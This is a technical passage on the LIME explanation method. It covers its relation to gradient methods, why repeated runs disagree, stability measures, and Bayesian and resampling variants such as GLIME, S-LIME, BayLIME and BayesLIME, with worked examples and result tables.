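A neural network is not linear, but a linear model may approximate it between the original image and the fully replaced one. The gradient at the original image is a poor basis for this approximation, because it can be almost zero when the network is confident. Integrated gradients instead averages the gradient along a straight path between the two images. It then multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the difference between the pixel's original and replacement values. Adding up the results within a superpixel gives an estimate of LIME's coefficient:

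β_j ≈ Σ (x_u − r_u) · (average gradient at pixel u), summed over the pixels u in superpixel j

Garreau and Mardaoui compared the two methods on 1,000 small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset and 1,000 photographs from an ImageNet competition. For each image, they listed the superpixels with the largest positive scores under each method, then used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the two lists overlapped.

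| Network | Images | Overlap, top 5 | Overlap, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 4 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| 8 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 12 layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| MobileNetV2 | ImageNet | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| DenseNet121 | ImageNet | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| InceptionV3 | ImageNet | 0.35 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.35 means that the two top-five lists typically share two or three superpixels. Random lists would score about 0.05 with 60 superpixels, so the two methods are related even for large networks. The relationship is too weak for one method to replace the other, and their coefficients differ considerably. When gradients are available, the estimate takes much less computation than LIME because it needs 20 gradient calculations instead of 1,000 queries.

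There is a closer link for tables if LIME does not use bins. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study a variant called C-LIME. It draws samples from a normal distribution centred on the instance, gives them equal weight and fits a linear model with no penalty. They compare it with SmoothGrad, which averages the model's gradient over random points near the instance. If both methods use the same normal distribution with covariance matrix Σ, they converge to the same vector:

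Σ⁻¹ cov(a, f(a))

where a is a random sample and cov(a, f(a)) lists the covariance of each feature with the output. When the features vary independently with the same variance σ², each coefficient is the feature's covariance with the output divided by σ².

The gradient of f(x) = x³ is zero at x = 0, but the function increases with x on both sides, and both methods give a coefficient of 3σ² there. The coefficient is 3 when σ = 1 and 0.03 when σ = 0.1. The spread of the samples thus has the same role as LIME's kernel width.

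C-LIME's explanations also change gradually as the instance moves. Agarwal and colleagues prove that moving the instance changes the coefficients by at most the distance moved times the model's steepest gradient, divided by 2σ. With a steepest gradient of 1 and σ = 0.5, a move of 0.1 changes the coefficient vector by at most 0.1. Default LIME has no such guarantee, and its coefficients can jump at a bin edge, as they did between the applicants aged 41 and 43.

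Removing the bins also solves the cancellation problem. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) proves that LIME without binning recovers the exact weights of a linear model in the limit, even with its usual kernel and ridge penalty. However, the explanations then lack the value ranges that make the default ones easier to read.

These links to gradients fail for models whose outputs change in steps. A decision tree or random forest has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the steps, so integrated gradients and SmoothGrad give every feature a score of zero. LIME still detects the steps because it compares outputs on either side of them. For a model that outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, C-LIME with σ = 1 gives a coefficient of about 0.4 at the threshold.

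## Why repeated runs disagree and how to stabilise them

The formulas for LIME's limiting values assume unlimited samples. A real run draws 1,000 or 5,000, and a second run with a different random seed draws different samples and produces different coefficients. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) ran LIME 100 times on one prediction of a random forest trained on breast cancer data. Each run used 1,000 samples and listed the five most important features, but only three features appeared consistently.

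### Reruns and neighbouring inputs

Researchers use "stability" for two properties. One, the meaning used here, is agreement between reruns on the same instance. The other, often called robustness, is that similar inputs get similar explanations. The survey by Knab and colleagues lists both under a single "stability issue", but they need different remedies. Drawing more samples makes reruns agree more closely, but it doesn't help when two similar loan applicants, aged 41 and 43, get different explanations because a bin edge falls between their ages.

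Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, measure robustness by the worst case near an instance:

L(x) = max over x′ within ε of x of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

Here e(x) is the list of coefficients for x. If moving the input by 0.1 can move the coefficients by 0.3, L(x) is at least 3. LIME and SHAP explanations hardly changed between neighbouring points for a linear classifier, but varied considerably for a small neural network. On handwritten digits, noise that barely affected the predicted probability dramatically changed LIME's explanation.

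This ratio also includes noise from rerunning LIME. If two runs on the same instance differ by 0.02, two inputs 0.01 apart can produce a ratio of 2 even when their explanations would converge to the same limit as the number of samples grows. Searching for the maximum ratio tends to select pairs inflated by this noise, and the paper does not mention fixing LIME's random seed.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the purpose of an explanation determines whether it should be steady when the model is not. A developer looking for faults needs to see everything that affects the output, including background noise in an image. Someone studying the underlying phenomenon needs the influences that persist from one input to the next, so the explanation may have to be steadier than the model. Khan, Hill and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction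 Functions*, prove that locally smooth models lead to robust explanations for several methods, including SHAP.

### Where the noise comes from

Runs disagree because the surrogate can't match all of the black box's outputs, so the coefficients that fit best depend on which samples are drawn. The black box adds no noise. If its output were exactly linear in the parts of the input, a surrogate fitted without a penalty would recover the same coefficients from almost any set of samples.

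In the "not bad film" example, the surrogate's error is 0.175 on every output. If the sampler keeps each word with probability one half and all samples count equally, the coefficients from a run with n samples have a standard deviation of about 0.35/√n. The coefficient of "bad" approaches +0.05 as n grows, but with 100 samples the standard deviation is 0.035, so the coefficient is negative in about one run in 13. With 1,000 samples the standard deviation is 0.011 and the sign almost never changes. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many samples.

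Very unequal weights make this worse. If 990 of 1,000 samples have almost no weight, the fit depends on the other ten. The ridge penalty can then shrink every coefficient close to zero, as it does with very narrow kernels. The coefficients then vary very little between runs in absolute terms, but they are so close to each other that the ranking of the features can change completely.

Feature selection can also make a small difference between runs visible, because each feature is either selected or left out. Zhou and colleagues demonstrate this with the output x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, where the three features are independent. Ordinary least squares would recover these coefficients exactly in every run. Lasso, with 1,000 samples, selected x₃ before x₂ in about 20% of runs, so a user who asked for the top two features would see the wrong pair in those runs.

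### Measuring agreement

The most common measure of agreement between runs is the Jaccard index, which is the number of features that both runs select divided by the number that at least one selects. Two top-five lists with four features in common contain six different features, so they score 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order of the features and the sign and size of their coefficients.

In *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020) propose two indices to measure whether repeated runs select the same features and give them similar coefficients. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the number of features two runs share, divided by the number of features per explanation and averaged over all pairs of runs. The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it takes the share of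 pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages these shares over the features.

Suppose three runs explain a credit decision with three features each:

| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.20 to 0.30 | 0.26 to 0.36 | 0.33 to 0.43 |
| Income | 0.50 to 0.60 | 0.52 to 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.58 |
| Debt | −0.25 to −0.15 | −0.22 to −0.12 | not selected |
| Years in job | not selected | not selected | 0.10 to 0.20 |

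Runs 1 and 2 share all three features, and each shares two with run 3, so the VSI is (1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3, or 78%. The average Jaccard index is lower, at 0.67, because it divides by the number of features that appear in either list. For the CSI, two of the three pairs of intervals overlap for age, and all pairs overlap for income and debt. The formula is undefined for "years in job", which appears in only one run and so has no pair. Without that feature, the CSI is (2/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 89%.

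The CSI can be high even when coefficients from different runs are far apart. Using fewer samples makes the coefficients noisier but also widens their intervals, so if the intervals are accurate and equally wide, about 99% of pairs overlap whether a run uses 100 samples or 100,000. A low CSI is more informative because it shows that the runs differ by more than their intervals allow for.

Visani and colleagues applied both indices to a credit model with 20 features, running LIME ten times and selecting seven features each time. They used the indices to find that a poor choice of kernel width and ridge penalty had made the explanations inconsistent. Computing the indices took about ten seconds on a laptop.

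### GLIME builds the weights into the sampling

*GLIME*, by Tan, Tian and Li, traces LIME's instability on images mainly to tiny sample weights. The paper gives the weight of a sample with k hidden superpixels as exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width. With a width of 0.25 and 20 superpixels, hiding one superpixel cuts the weight to about 10⁻⁷, and hiding half of them cuts it to about 10⁻⁷⁰. Only about two random samples in 100,000 hide fewer than two superpixels, so almost every sample has a weight close to zero.

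The package's default weights are much larger. With the cosine distance that Garreau and Mardaoui describe, a sample with half of its superpixels hidden gets a weight of about 0.5. According to an appendix to *GLIME*, Tan and colleagues instead used L2 (straight-line) distance, citing the 2016 paper's recommendation for images. Cosine distance never exceeds 1 here, but L2 distance is √k when k superpixels are hidden, so a width of 0.25 defines a far smaller neighbourhood under L2. *GLIME*'s results for LIME therefore apply to the L2 setting. Under the cosine default, 1,000 samples of an image with 60 superpixels are equivalent to about 950 equally weighted ones, so tiny weights don't explain why runs disagree.

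GLIME draws each sample with a probability proportional to its weight times its original probability, and then gives all samples equal weight. For images, this amounts to keeping each superpixel independently with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−1/σ²))

As the number of samples grows, GLIME-Binomial converges to the same explanation as LIME with the same kernel. It does not query the model on samples with negligible weight, and the surrogate's fitting errors outweigh the regularisation penalty after relatively few samples.

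Tan and colleagues compared the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, with ten random seeds per photograph and the same superpixels in every run. At a width of 0.25, LIME's top-20 lists had a Jaccard index of about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples, so two lists shared about 11 of their 20 superpixels. GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. LIME's R² was close to zero at this width because its surrogate predicted almost the same output for every sample. Removing the weights made LIME more stable at small widths, while removing the penalty helped only a little.

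The agreement between GLIME's own runs depends on the width:

| Kernel width | GLIME-Binomial, 128 samples | GLIME-Binomial, 1,024 samples | GLIME-Gauss, 1,024 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.952 | 0.998 | 0.911 |
| 0.5 | 0.596 | 0.772 | 0.912 |
| 1 | 0.533 | 0.725 | 0.915 |
| 5 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.910 |

The near-perfect score at a width of 0.25 is suspicious. If the experiment followed the published formula, it kept each superpixel with a probability of 0.9999999. For an image with 60 superpixels, fewer than one run in 100 would then contain any altered images among its 1,024 samples. A regression on identical copies of the original cannot estimate how each superpixel affects the prediction. Every run could still return the same ranking, but that agreement would not show which superpixels matter.

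The bottom row is more relevant to ordinary users. At a width of 5, GLIME-Binomial keeps each superpixel with a probability of 0.51, almost the same as LIME. For an image with 40 superpixels, the corresponding L2 weights are around 0.45 for most samples, close to those from the cosine default. Default LIME's top-20 lists should therefore score somewhere near 0.66 with about 1,000 samples.

GLIME-Gauss adds normally distributed noise to the image instead of hiding superpixels, so it needs no reference value, which removes another source of disagreement. When Tan and colleagues ran LIME with six different reference values, its choice of the most important superpixel had a Jaccard index below 0.7 even with more than 2,000 samples. But the coefficients of GLIME-Gauss describe how the model responds to noise rather than to the removal of a region.

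A small user study also favoured GLIME. Ten participants rated from 1 to 5 how well explanations of correct predictions matched their own understanding. LIME averaged 2.96 and GLIME 3.37. For wrong predictions, ten participants rated how much the explanations helped them understand the error, and LIME averaged 2.33 and GLIME 3.42. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations were, not whether participants had identified the real cause of an error.

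### How many samples are enough?

*GLIME* also compares the two methods by the number of samples that guarantees a given precision. Let ε be the largest acceptable distance between a run's coefficients and their limit, δ the acceptable probability of exceeding it, and d the number of superpixels. Apart from constant factors, these numbers of samples are sufficient:

| Method | Sufficient number of samples |
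|---|---|
| LIME, L2 distance, with penalty | d⁹ · 2^(8d) · e^(8/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε² |
| GLIME-Binomial | d⁵ · e^(4/σ²) · log(4d/δ) / ε² |
| LIME, cosine distance, no penalty | d⁷ · e^(4/σ²) · log(8d/δ) / ε² |

The last row comes from Garreau and Mardaoui. Tan and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that LIME needs exponentially more samples than GLIME. The bounds do not prove this, because they only give a number of samples that is enough, and LIME might need far fewer. The factor 2^(8d) is also absent from the bound for cosine distance without a penalty.

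None of these bounds helps a user choose a sample size. At a width of σ = 0.25, the factor e^(4/σ²) alone is about 6 × 10²⁷. The dependence on ε is more useful because it implies that 100 times as many samples are enough to cut the error to a tenth. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same dependence for C-LIME.

### S-LIME tests whether to keep sampling

OptiLIME makes runs agree more by widening the kernel, which changes what the coefficients describe. S-LIME (a different method from the *s-LIME* of 2022) keeps the kernel unchanged and adds samples until the choice of features is unlikely to change.

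It selects features one at a time. At each step, the next feature is the one most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the surrogate does not yet explain. Before accepting it, S-LIME compares the two leading candidates and continues only if

c₁ − c₂ > Z · √(2s²/n)

Here c₁ and c₂ are the strengths of the two correlations, and s² is the estimated variance of the difference between the two candidate features' contributions from a single sample. Z is 1.645 for an error rate of 5%. The factor of 2 is needed because the test checks whether a second run, with its own sampling noise, would put the two features in the same order.

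If the test fails, its p-value indicates how many samples to draw next:

n′ = n · (Z / Z_p)²

where Z_p is the normal quantile for the p-value. With 1,000 samples and a p-value of 0.2, Z_p is 0.84 and the next attempt uses about 3,800 samples. If two features matter equally, no number of samples can settle their order, so the user has to set a maximum.

Zhou and colleagues ran both methods 20 times on each of 50 patients from two medical datasets. One black box was a 30-feature random forest for breast cancer. The other was a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at each of 24 time points, or 600 features. The table gives the average Jaccard index.

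| Features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Top 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

In the S-LIME paper's experiments, LIME used 1,000 samples, although its usual setting for tabular data is 5,000. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the breast cancer data and 100,000 for the sepsis data. The paper does not show how LIME performs with as many samples, so much of the gain in stability may come from more sampling. S-LIME's advantage is that it can stop early on easy instances and continue sampling on hard ones. It tests only the order in which features enter the local model, so the coefficients may still vary. Bayesian versions of LIME address this by attaching an interval to each coefficient.

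### DLIME removes the random sampling

*DLIME* (Zafar and Khan, 2019) uses no random samples. It groups the training data by hierarchical clustering, which starts with every row as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. It then finds the training row nearest to the instance and fits a linear regression to all the rows in that row's cluster. The same instance always leads to the same cluster, so every rerun gives the same explanation.

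Zafar and Khan tested DLIME and LIME on three medical datasets, running each method ten times on one randomly chosen instance for each combination of dataset and black-box model. They measured disagreement between runs by Jaccard distance (1 minus the Jaccard index). LIME's average distance was 9% to 18% for random forests and 39% to 58% for neural networks. DLIME's was always zero because the method is deterministic.

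Zafar and Khan did not measure how closely DLIME's surrogates matched the black boxes, and there is reason to doubt that the match was good. The clustering produced only two clusters per dataset, so the "neighbourhood" of an instance could be half of the data or more. Unless the regression weights the rows by their distance from the instance, every instance in a cluster gets the same explanation. In small datasets, a cluster may instead have too few rows. The hepatitis data had only 80 complete records, 64 of them for training, so the smaller cluster had at most 32 rows for about 20 features. Zafar and Khan acknowledge that the number of rows may affect accuracy. DLIME also needs the training data, whereas LIME's samplers for text and images do not.

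### Agreement without accuracy

Fixing the random seed gives ordinary LIME the same perfect stability score as DLIME, because every rerun then draws the same samples and returns the same coefficients. Those coefficients still contain sampling error. Agreement between runs therefore doesn't show that an explanation is accurate, since a program that always ranked age as the most important feature, whatever the model, would also be perfectly stable.

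LIME can also repeat the same mistake across runs. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) created data with eight features, three of which divide it into six regions. Within each region, a known set of three features determines the label. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly selected the features that separate the regions and missed those that mattered locally. More samples would only have made this choice more consistent. When they reduced the spread of the samples to a tenth in one region, LIME selected the right features.

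In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, an American tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They call LIME's explanations of this model trustworthy because the selected features varied little between runs and were the same for two defendants. Their experiment with the eight features, however, shows why such consistency is not enough to justify trust.

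A less robust method can still give more accurate explanations. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared LIME, SHAP and a third method, using as black boxes logistic regression and naive Bayes, which are simple enough to provide reference explanations. LIME's explanations were the least robust to changes in the input but came closest to the reference.

More recent results also show that a surrogate's fit and the agreement between runs are separate properties. *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement* (Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene, June 2026) reports explanations of network traffic classifiers, with 30 runs per setting and 5,000 samples per run. With normally distributed samples and a decision tree as the surrogate, R² was about 1 for all four classifiers, but for one of them the top-ten lists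 had a Jaccard index of only 0.71. With the usual ridge regression, R² fell as low as 0.047, a poor fit that a user would miss by checking only how well the lists agreed.

Some researchers still confuse stability with fidelity. Nanduri, Hussain and Bui (2026), in *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation*, run LIME ten times and measure how much the coefficients vary around their average. They take a score near 1 as evidence that the surrogate is a good linear approximation, but the score only compares LIME's coefficients with one another. In the "not bad film" example, enough samples would bring the score arbitrarily close to 1, while the surrogate would still give the review 0.625 instead of the model's 0.8.

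## Putting error bars on an explanation with Bayesian regression

Running LIME ten times shows how much its coefficients vary, but takes ten times as many queries. Bayesian regression can estimate this variation from a single run. It gives each coefficient a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before any queries. Combining it with the black box's outputs gives the posterior, which narrows as samples accumulate. A 95% credible interval holds 95% of the posterior's probability. If the interval for "age" runs from 0.02 to 0.10, the coefficient has a 95% chance of lying in that range, provided the regression's assumptions hold.

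BayLIME and BayesLIME use this idea for different purposes. BayLIME puts outside knowledge into the prior to make explanations more stable. BayesLIME uses a prior that carries almost no information and reports the credible intervals.

### How the prior and the samples combine

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *BayLIME*, assume that the black box's output equals the surrogate's output plus normally distributed noise. The noise has precision α, where precision means 1 divided by the variance. The prior for the coefficients is a normal distribution with means μ₀ and precision λ. The posterior means are then

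μ = (λI + αZᵀWZ)⁻¹ (λμ₀ + αZᵀWZ β̂)

where I is the identity matrix, Z and W contain the perturbed samples and their weights, and β̂ is the ordinary weighted least-squares estimate. With one standardised numeric feature, no bins and n samples of weight 1, this becomes approximately

μ = (λμ₀ + αnβ̂) / (λ + αn)

The posterior mean averages the prior mean and the sample estimate, weighting each by its precision. The posterior precision is the sum of these two precisions, λ + αn.

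Suppose earlier evidence suggests a coefficient of 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, so λ = 1/0.05² = 400. The surrogate typically misses the black box's output by 0.2, so α = 1/0.2² = 25. The prior therefore counts as much as 400/25 = 16 samples. If the samples alone always give an estimate of 0.10, the posterior changes as follows:

| Samples | Posterior mean | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
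| None | 0.30 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.20 | 0.13 to 0.27 |
| 64 | 0.14 | 0.10 to 0.18 |
| 1,600 | 0.10 | 0.09 to 0.11 |

If the prior means are all zero, the formula is the same as that of ridge regression with a penalty of λ/α. So LIME's default penalty of 1 amounts to a weak prior belief that no part of the input has any effect.

### Prior knowledge in BayLIME

BayLIME has three options for the prior. Without prior knowledge, it sets μ₀ to zero and estimates λ and α from the samples. With partial knowledge, the user supplies μ₀ and λ, and BayLIME estimates only α. With full knowledge, the user supplies all three.

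Zhao and colleagues tried priors from three sources. The simplest was the average of LIME's explanations for similar instances. The second was Grad-CAM, which uses gradients from a late layer of an image network to draw a heat map of important areas. Because Grad-CAM needs those gradients, BayLIME no longer treats the model as a black box when it uses this prior. The third was Neural Cleanse, a tool that checks networks for backdoors. A backdoor makes a network give a label chosen by an attacker whenever a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the image. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, and BayLIME uses the result as a first guess at the important pixels.

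The user also has to decide how much the prior counts, and the rule for Grad-CAM is rough. The last convolutional layer of Inception V3 produces 2,048 maps of 8 × 8 values for an image 299 pixels wide. Zhao and colleagues treat each map as one perturbed sample with a weight of 8/299, which gives λ = 54.8. This number depends on the network's architecture, not on how accurate Grad-CAM is.

They tested three properties:

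- **Consistency.** They explained the same house-price predictions 200 times and measured how well the feature rankings agreed. LIME's rankings agreed poorly with fewer than about 200 samples. BayLIME without prior knowledge did no better, but informative priors raised the agreement, and stronger priors raised it more.
- **Robustness to the kernel width.** They drew 5,000 random pairs of widths and compared how far the explanation moved with how far the width moved. Again, only the versions with informative priors improved on LIME.
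- **Fidelity.** With Grad-CAM as the prior, BayLIME did better than LIME, Kernel SHAP and Grad-CAM on tests that remove or add superpixels in order of importance. The advantage was clearest between 100 and 400 samples and shrank as the number grew.

The backdoor experiment is the most informative because the correct explanation is known. On 500 attacked images of traffic signs, Zhao and colleagues measured the overlap between the highlighted pixels and the true trigger, using the Jaccard coefficient, and the average distance from the highlighted pixels to the trigger, as a share of the image's diagonal.

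| Attack | Measure | Neural Cleanse | LIME | BayLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.000 | 0.385 | 0.406 |
| BadNet | Distance (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.212 | 0.178 |
| TrojanAttack | Overlap (higher is better) | 0.150 | 0.599 | 0.637 |
| TrojanAttack | Distance (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.072 | 0.049 |

BayLIME beat LIME on both measures, though the gains in overlap were small. For BadNet, the prior missed the trigger entirely but was close enough to help. Neural Cleanse alone was still the best of the three by distance.

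### When the prior takes over

A strong prior scores well on the first two tests whether or not it is correct. With a large enough λ, BayLIME returns μ₀ on every run and at every kernel width, regardless of how the black box behaves. Zhao and colleagues concede that a bad prior could make explanations "consistently and robustly bad", but they argue that a prior is evidence and that ignoring evidence without a good reason is also a mistake. They rule out choosing a prior for how convincing its explanations look.

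This defence is reasonable when the prior comes from a tool with a good record on similar models, but weaker when it comes from explanations of similar instances, because those may share LIME's errors. Averaging earlier explanations also uses the queries that went into them, so part of the gain in consistency comes from having more samples.

The credible interval may not show that the prior and the samples disagree. In the example with 16 samples, the prior mean is 0.30 and the samples give 0.10. The posterior interval, 0.13 to 0.27, contains neither value. It is also as wide as it would be if both were 0.20, because when λ and α are fixed, the posterior precision depends only on their values and the number of samples. A user can look for such conflicts by refitting the same samples with a prior centred on zero, which needs no further queries.

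### Intervals from BayesLIME

BayesLIME leaves LIME's coefficients as they are and adds intervals to them. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, use the model

f(h(z)) = w·z + ε, with ε ~ N(0, σ²/π(z)) and w ~ N(0, σ²I)

where w is the vector of coefficients and ε is the surrogate's error, which may be larger for samples with a small weight π(z). The prior for σ² is so weak that the samples determine it almost entirely. With the same samples and weights as LIME, the posterior means equal LIME's coefficients.

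The method produces two measures of uncertainty: intervals that describe how precisely the samples determine the coefficients, and a distribution for ε that describes how badly the surrogate fits the black box. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink toward zero width, while the spread of ε converges to the error of the best linear surrogate.

Slack and colleagues use the intervals to estimate how many samples an explanation needs. The user first draws a small number S, and the formula gives the number still missing:

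G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/q)²) − S

Here s² is the sum of the weighted squared errors divided by S, π̄ is the average weight, and q is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The factor of 4 comes from assuming that the sampler keeps each part with probability one half, which is true of LIME's image sampler but not of its samplers for text or tables. The paper calls W the width of the interval, but in the formula it is half the width.

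For "not bad film", the surrogate's error is 0.175 on every output. With equal weights, an interval of ±0.05 needs 4 × 0.175² / (0.05/1.96)², or about 188 samples, so a user who has already drawn 100 needs 88 more. On images of the handwritten digit 4, the estimates ranged from 200 to 5,000 samples for the loosest target and up to 20,000 for stricter ones. When Slack and colleagues drew the recommended number, the intervals were close to the requested size. A fixed default of 1,000 samples would have been more than some images needed and too few for others.

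To save queries, BayesLIME can also choose its samples, a technique the paper calls focused sampling. It generates a batch of candidates and calculates the variance of the surrogate's prediction for each one:

var(z) = (zᵀVz + 1) · s² · N/(N − 2), with V = (ZᵀWZ + I)⁻¹

N is the number of samples so far. The program then queries the black box mostly on high-variance candidates, refits the surrogate and repeats. On 100 photographs of French bulldogs, this focused sampling took about 300 queries to come within a set distance of a fit with 10,000 samples, while random sampling took about 450.

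The black box's outputs affect this variance only through s², which is the same for every candidate. Focused sampling therefore selects combinations of parts that the earlier samples covered poorly, rather than places where the black box departs from the linear surrogate.

Slack and colleagues also report that their Bayesian versions of LIME and Kernel SHAP were on average 53% more robust to small changes in the input. For LIME, the intervals can't have caused this improvement, because they don't change the coefficients. The more likely cause is focused sampling, which the Bayesian versions also used in that comparison.

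### Do the intervals hold what they promise?

If 95% intervals are well calibrated, about 95% of them contain the value they estimate. Slack and colleagues computed BayesLIME's intervals from 100 samples and checked how often they contained the coefficient from a fit with 10,000. The rates were between 91.4% and 97.2% on 13 tabular and image datasets. A strong prior could make calibration worse. When the prior assumed almost no error and was given the weight of 100 earlier samples, the rate for images of one digit fell to 72.2%.

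In *EBLIME*, Zhong, Bhattacharya and Bukkapatnam (2023) repeated the test and got much worse results for BayesLIME, especially with more samples. Their method, EBLIME, treats the strength of the ridge penalty as another unknown with its own prior, whereas BayesLIME ties the prior spread of the coefficients to the size of the surrogate's error.

| Data | BayesLIME, 100 samples (Slack and colleagues) | BayesLIME, 100 samples (Zhong and colleagues) | BayesLIME, 400 samples (Zhong and colleagues) | EBLIME, 400 samples |
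|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 95.5% | 45.7% | 9.8% | 95.7% |
| French bulldog | 94.8% | 84.1% | 43.5% | 97.4% |
| Broccoli | 91.4% | 81.0% | 47.1% | 100.0% |
| German Credit | 96.9% | 90.5% | 91.5% | 98.1% |

Zhong and colleagues suggest that BayesLIME's intervals narrow around the wrong value. This is surprising because BayesLIME's posterior means should equal LIME's coefficients. The two programs may have run with different settings, or the ridge penalty may be responsible. According to *GLIME*, this penalty can dominate the fit when the weights are tiny, so it could hold the coefficients near zero at 400 samples but not at 10,000. Neither paper settles the question, so users can't assume that BayesLIME's intervals are calibrated on a new model.

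Another risk is that very unequal weights can make the intervals too narrow. BayesLIME's formula divides the weighted squared errors by the total number of samples, including those with almost no weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 samples have a weight of 1 and the rest have almost none. The formula then puts the surrogate's typical error at a tenth of its true size, so the intervals are about a tenth as wide as they should be. This happens because the Bayesian regression assumes huge errors on samples with tiny weights, but errors on probabilities cannot grow that large.

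EBLIME's high rates of containing the benchmark should also be treated with some caution, because its prior for σ² widens the intervals. If the surrogate's typical error is 0.1 and all weights are 1, then with 100 samples the intervals are about 1.7 times as wide as the errors justify, and with 400 samples about 1.2 times. Intervals that contain the benchmark 100% of the time are too wide. In a practical test on 69 ultrasound images of 3D-printed parts, EBLIME's top five superpixels covered the defect in 50 images, compared with 48 for LIME and BayesLIME.

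### Other Bayesian and resampling methods

UnRAvEL replaces the linear surrogate with a Gaussian process, a flexible model that gives a prediction and its uncertainty at every point. In *Select Wisely and Explain*, Saini and Prasad (2021) use the Gaussian process to pick samples one at a time, favouring points close to the instance where the prediction is uncertain. UnRAvEL-LIME then fits a sparse linear model to the chosen samples, so the user still gets ordinary coefficients.

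Saini and Prasad ran each method repeatedly with 100 samples per run and compared the resulting top-five lists by Jaccard distance, where 0 means identical lists. On three classification datasets, the average distance was 0.52 to 0.83 for LIME and 0.15 to 0.30 for UnRAvEL's own importance scores. BayLIME's distances were within 0.006 of LIME's on all five datasets, which fits the finding that BayLIME helps only when it has an informative prior. UnRAvEL samples closer to the instance as its search continues, so its runs may agree partly because they cover a smaller neighbourhood.

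Li, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *G–LIME*, take their prior from an explanation of the whole model. They first compute this global explanation from a dataset, then fit a local one that balances closeness to it against using few features. They rank features by the order in which they enter the local explanation as the penalty on features is reduced. They report more stable and more accurate results than LIME's. But such a prior pulls every explanation towards the model's general behaviour, which could hide a feature that matters only for the instance being explained.

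*BMB-LIME* (Hung and Lee, 2024) also changes the surrogate, using regression splines, which are curves built from straight pieces whose slopes can differ. It fits the splines to many resampled datasets and combines them, then uses a Bayesian model to describe the uncertainty of each feature's contribution. This is meant to keep the error bars while following a curved decision boundary.

Resampling can also produce intervals without a prior. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Local Model Explanations Without Model Access*, Ahn, Grana and colleagues (2023) address the case where the user has a fixed list of inputs and outputs and cannot query the model again. Their method takes the points nearest the instance, repeatedly fits a polynomial to random subsets of them, and records the slope at the instance each time. The middle 95% of these slopes form the interval. *Uncertainty Quantification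 of Surrogate Explanations* (2021) also fits many resampled surrogates, but examines how consistently they rank the features.

Ahn and colleagues tested their intervals against the true slopes of a known function, which is a harder test than comparing them with a larger run of the same method. When BayesLIME was adapted to the fixed list and allowed to fit curves, its intervals contained the true slope at most about 80% of the time unless they were impractically wide. The resampling method's intervals contained it more often, but they also depend on the user's settings. Larger subsets overlap more and give narrower intervals, and the user cannot tell which setting is right without knowing the true slope.

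*Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) introduces EAGLE, which also selects informative samples. In two datasets on credit and income, its 90% intervals for randomly chosen people were narrower than those of BayesLIME and BayLIME. Narrower intervals are an improvement only if they still contain the right value often enough, and comparing widths does not test that. *ConformaDecompose* (2026) explains why a particular prediction is uncertain. It uses conformal prediction, which sets the width of a prediction interval from a model's errors on held-out data. These intervals apply to the model's output, so they cannot serve as error bars for LIME's coefficients.

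### What an interval leaves out

Zhang and colleagues distinguish three sources of uncertainty in LIME: random sampling, the choice of settings such as neighbourhood size, and variation in how credible explanations are across instances. A credible interval from a single run covers the uncertainty from random sampling. A poorly fitting surrogate widens the interval, because larger errors make the coefficients noisier, but enough samples will narrow any interval.

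The word "bad" in "not bad film" is an example. With equal weights and each word kept half of the time, its interval develops as follows:

| Samples | 95% interval for "bad" | Surrogate's typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −0.02 to +0.12 | 0.175 |
| 1,000 | +0.03 to +0.07 | 0.175 |
| 10,000 | +0.043 to +0.057 | 0.175 |

None of these intervals contains either of the word's actual effects, which are +0.4 with "not" and −0.3 without it. The last interval estimates their average very precisely, and a reader could easily take that as proof that "bad" has a small positive influence on this review. The error column does not improve, so BayesLIME's measure of misfit, or R², should be reported next to the interval.

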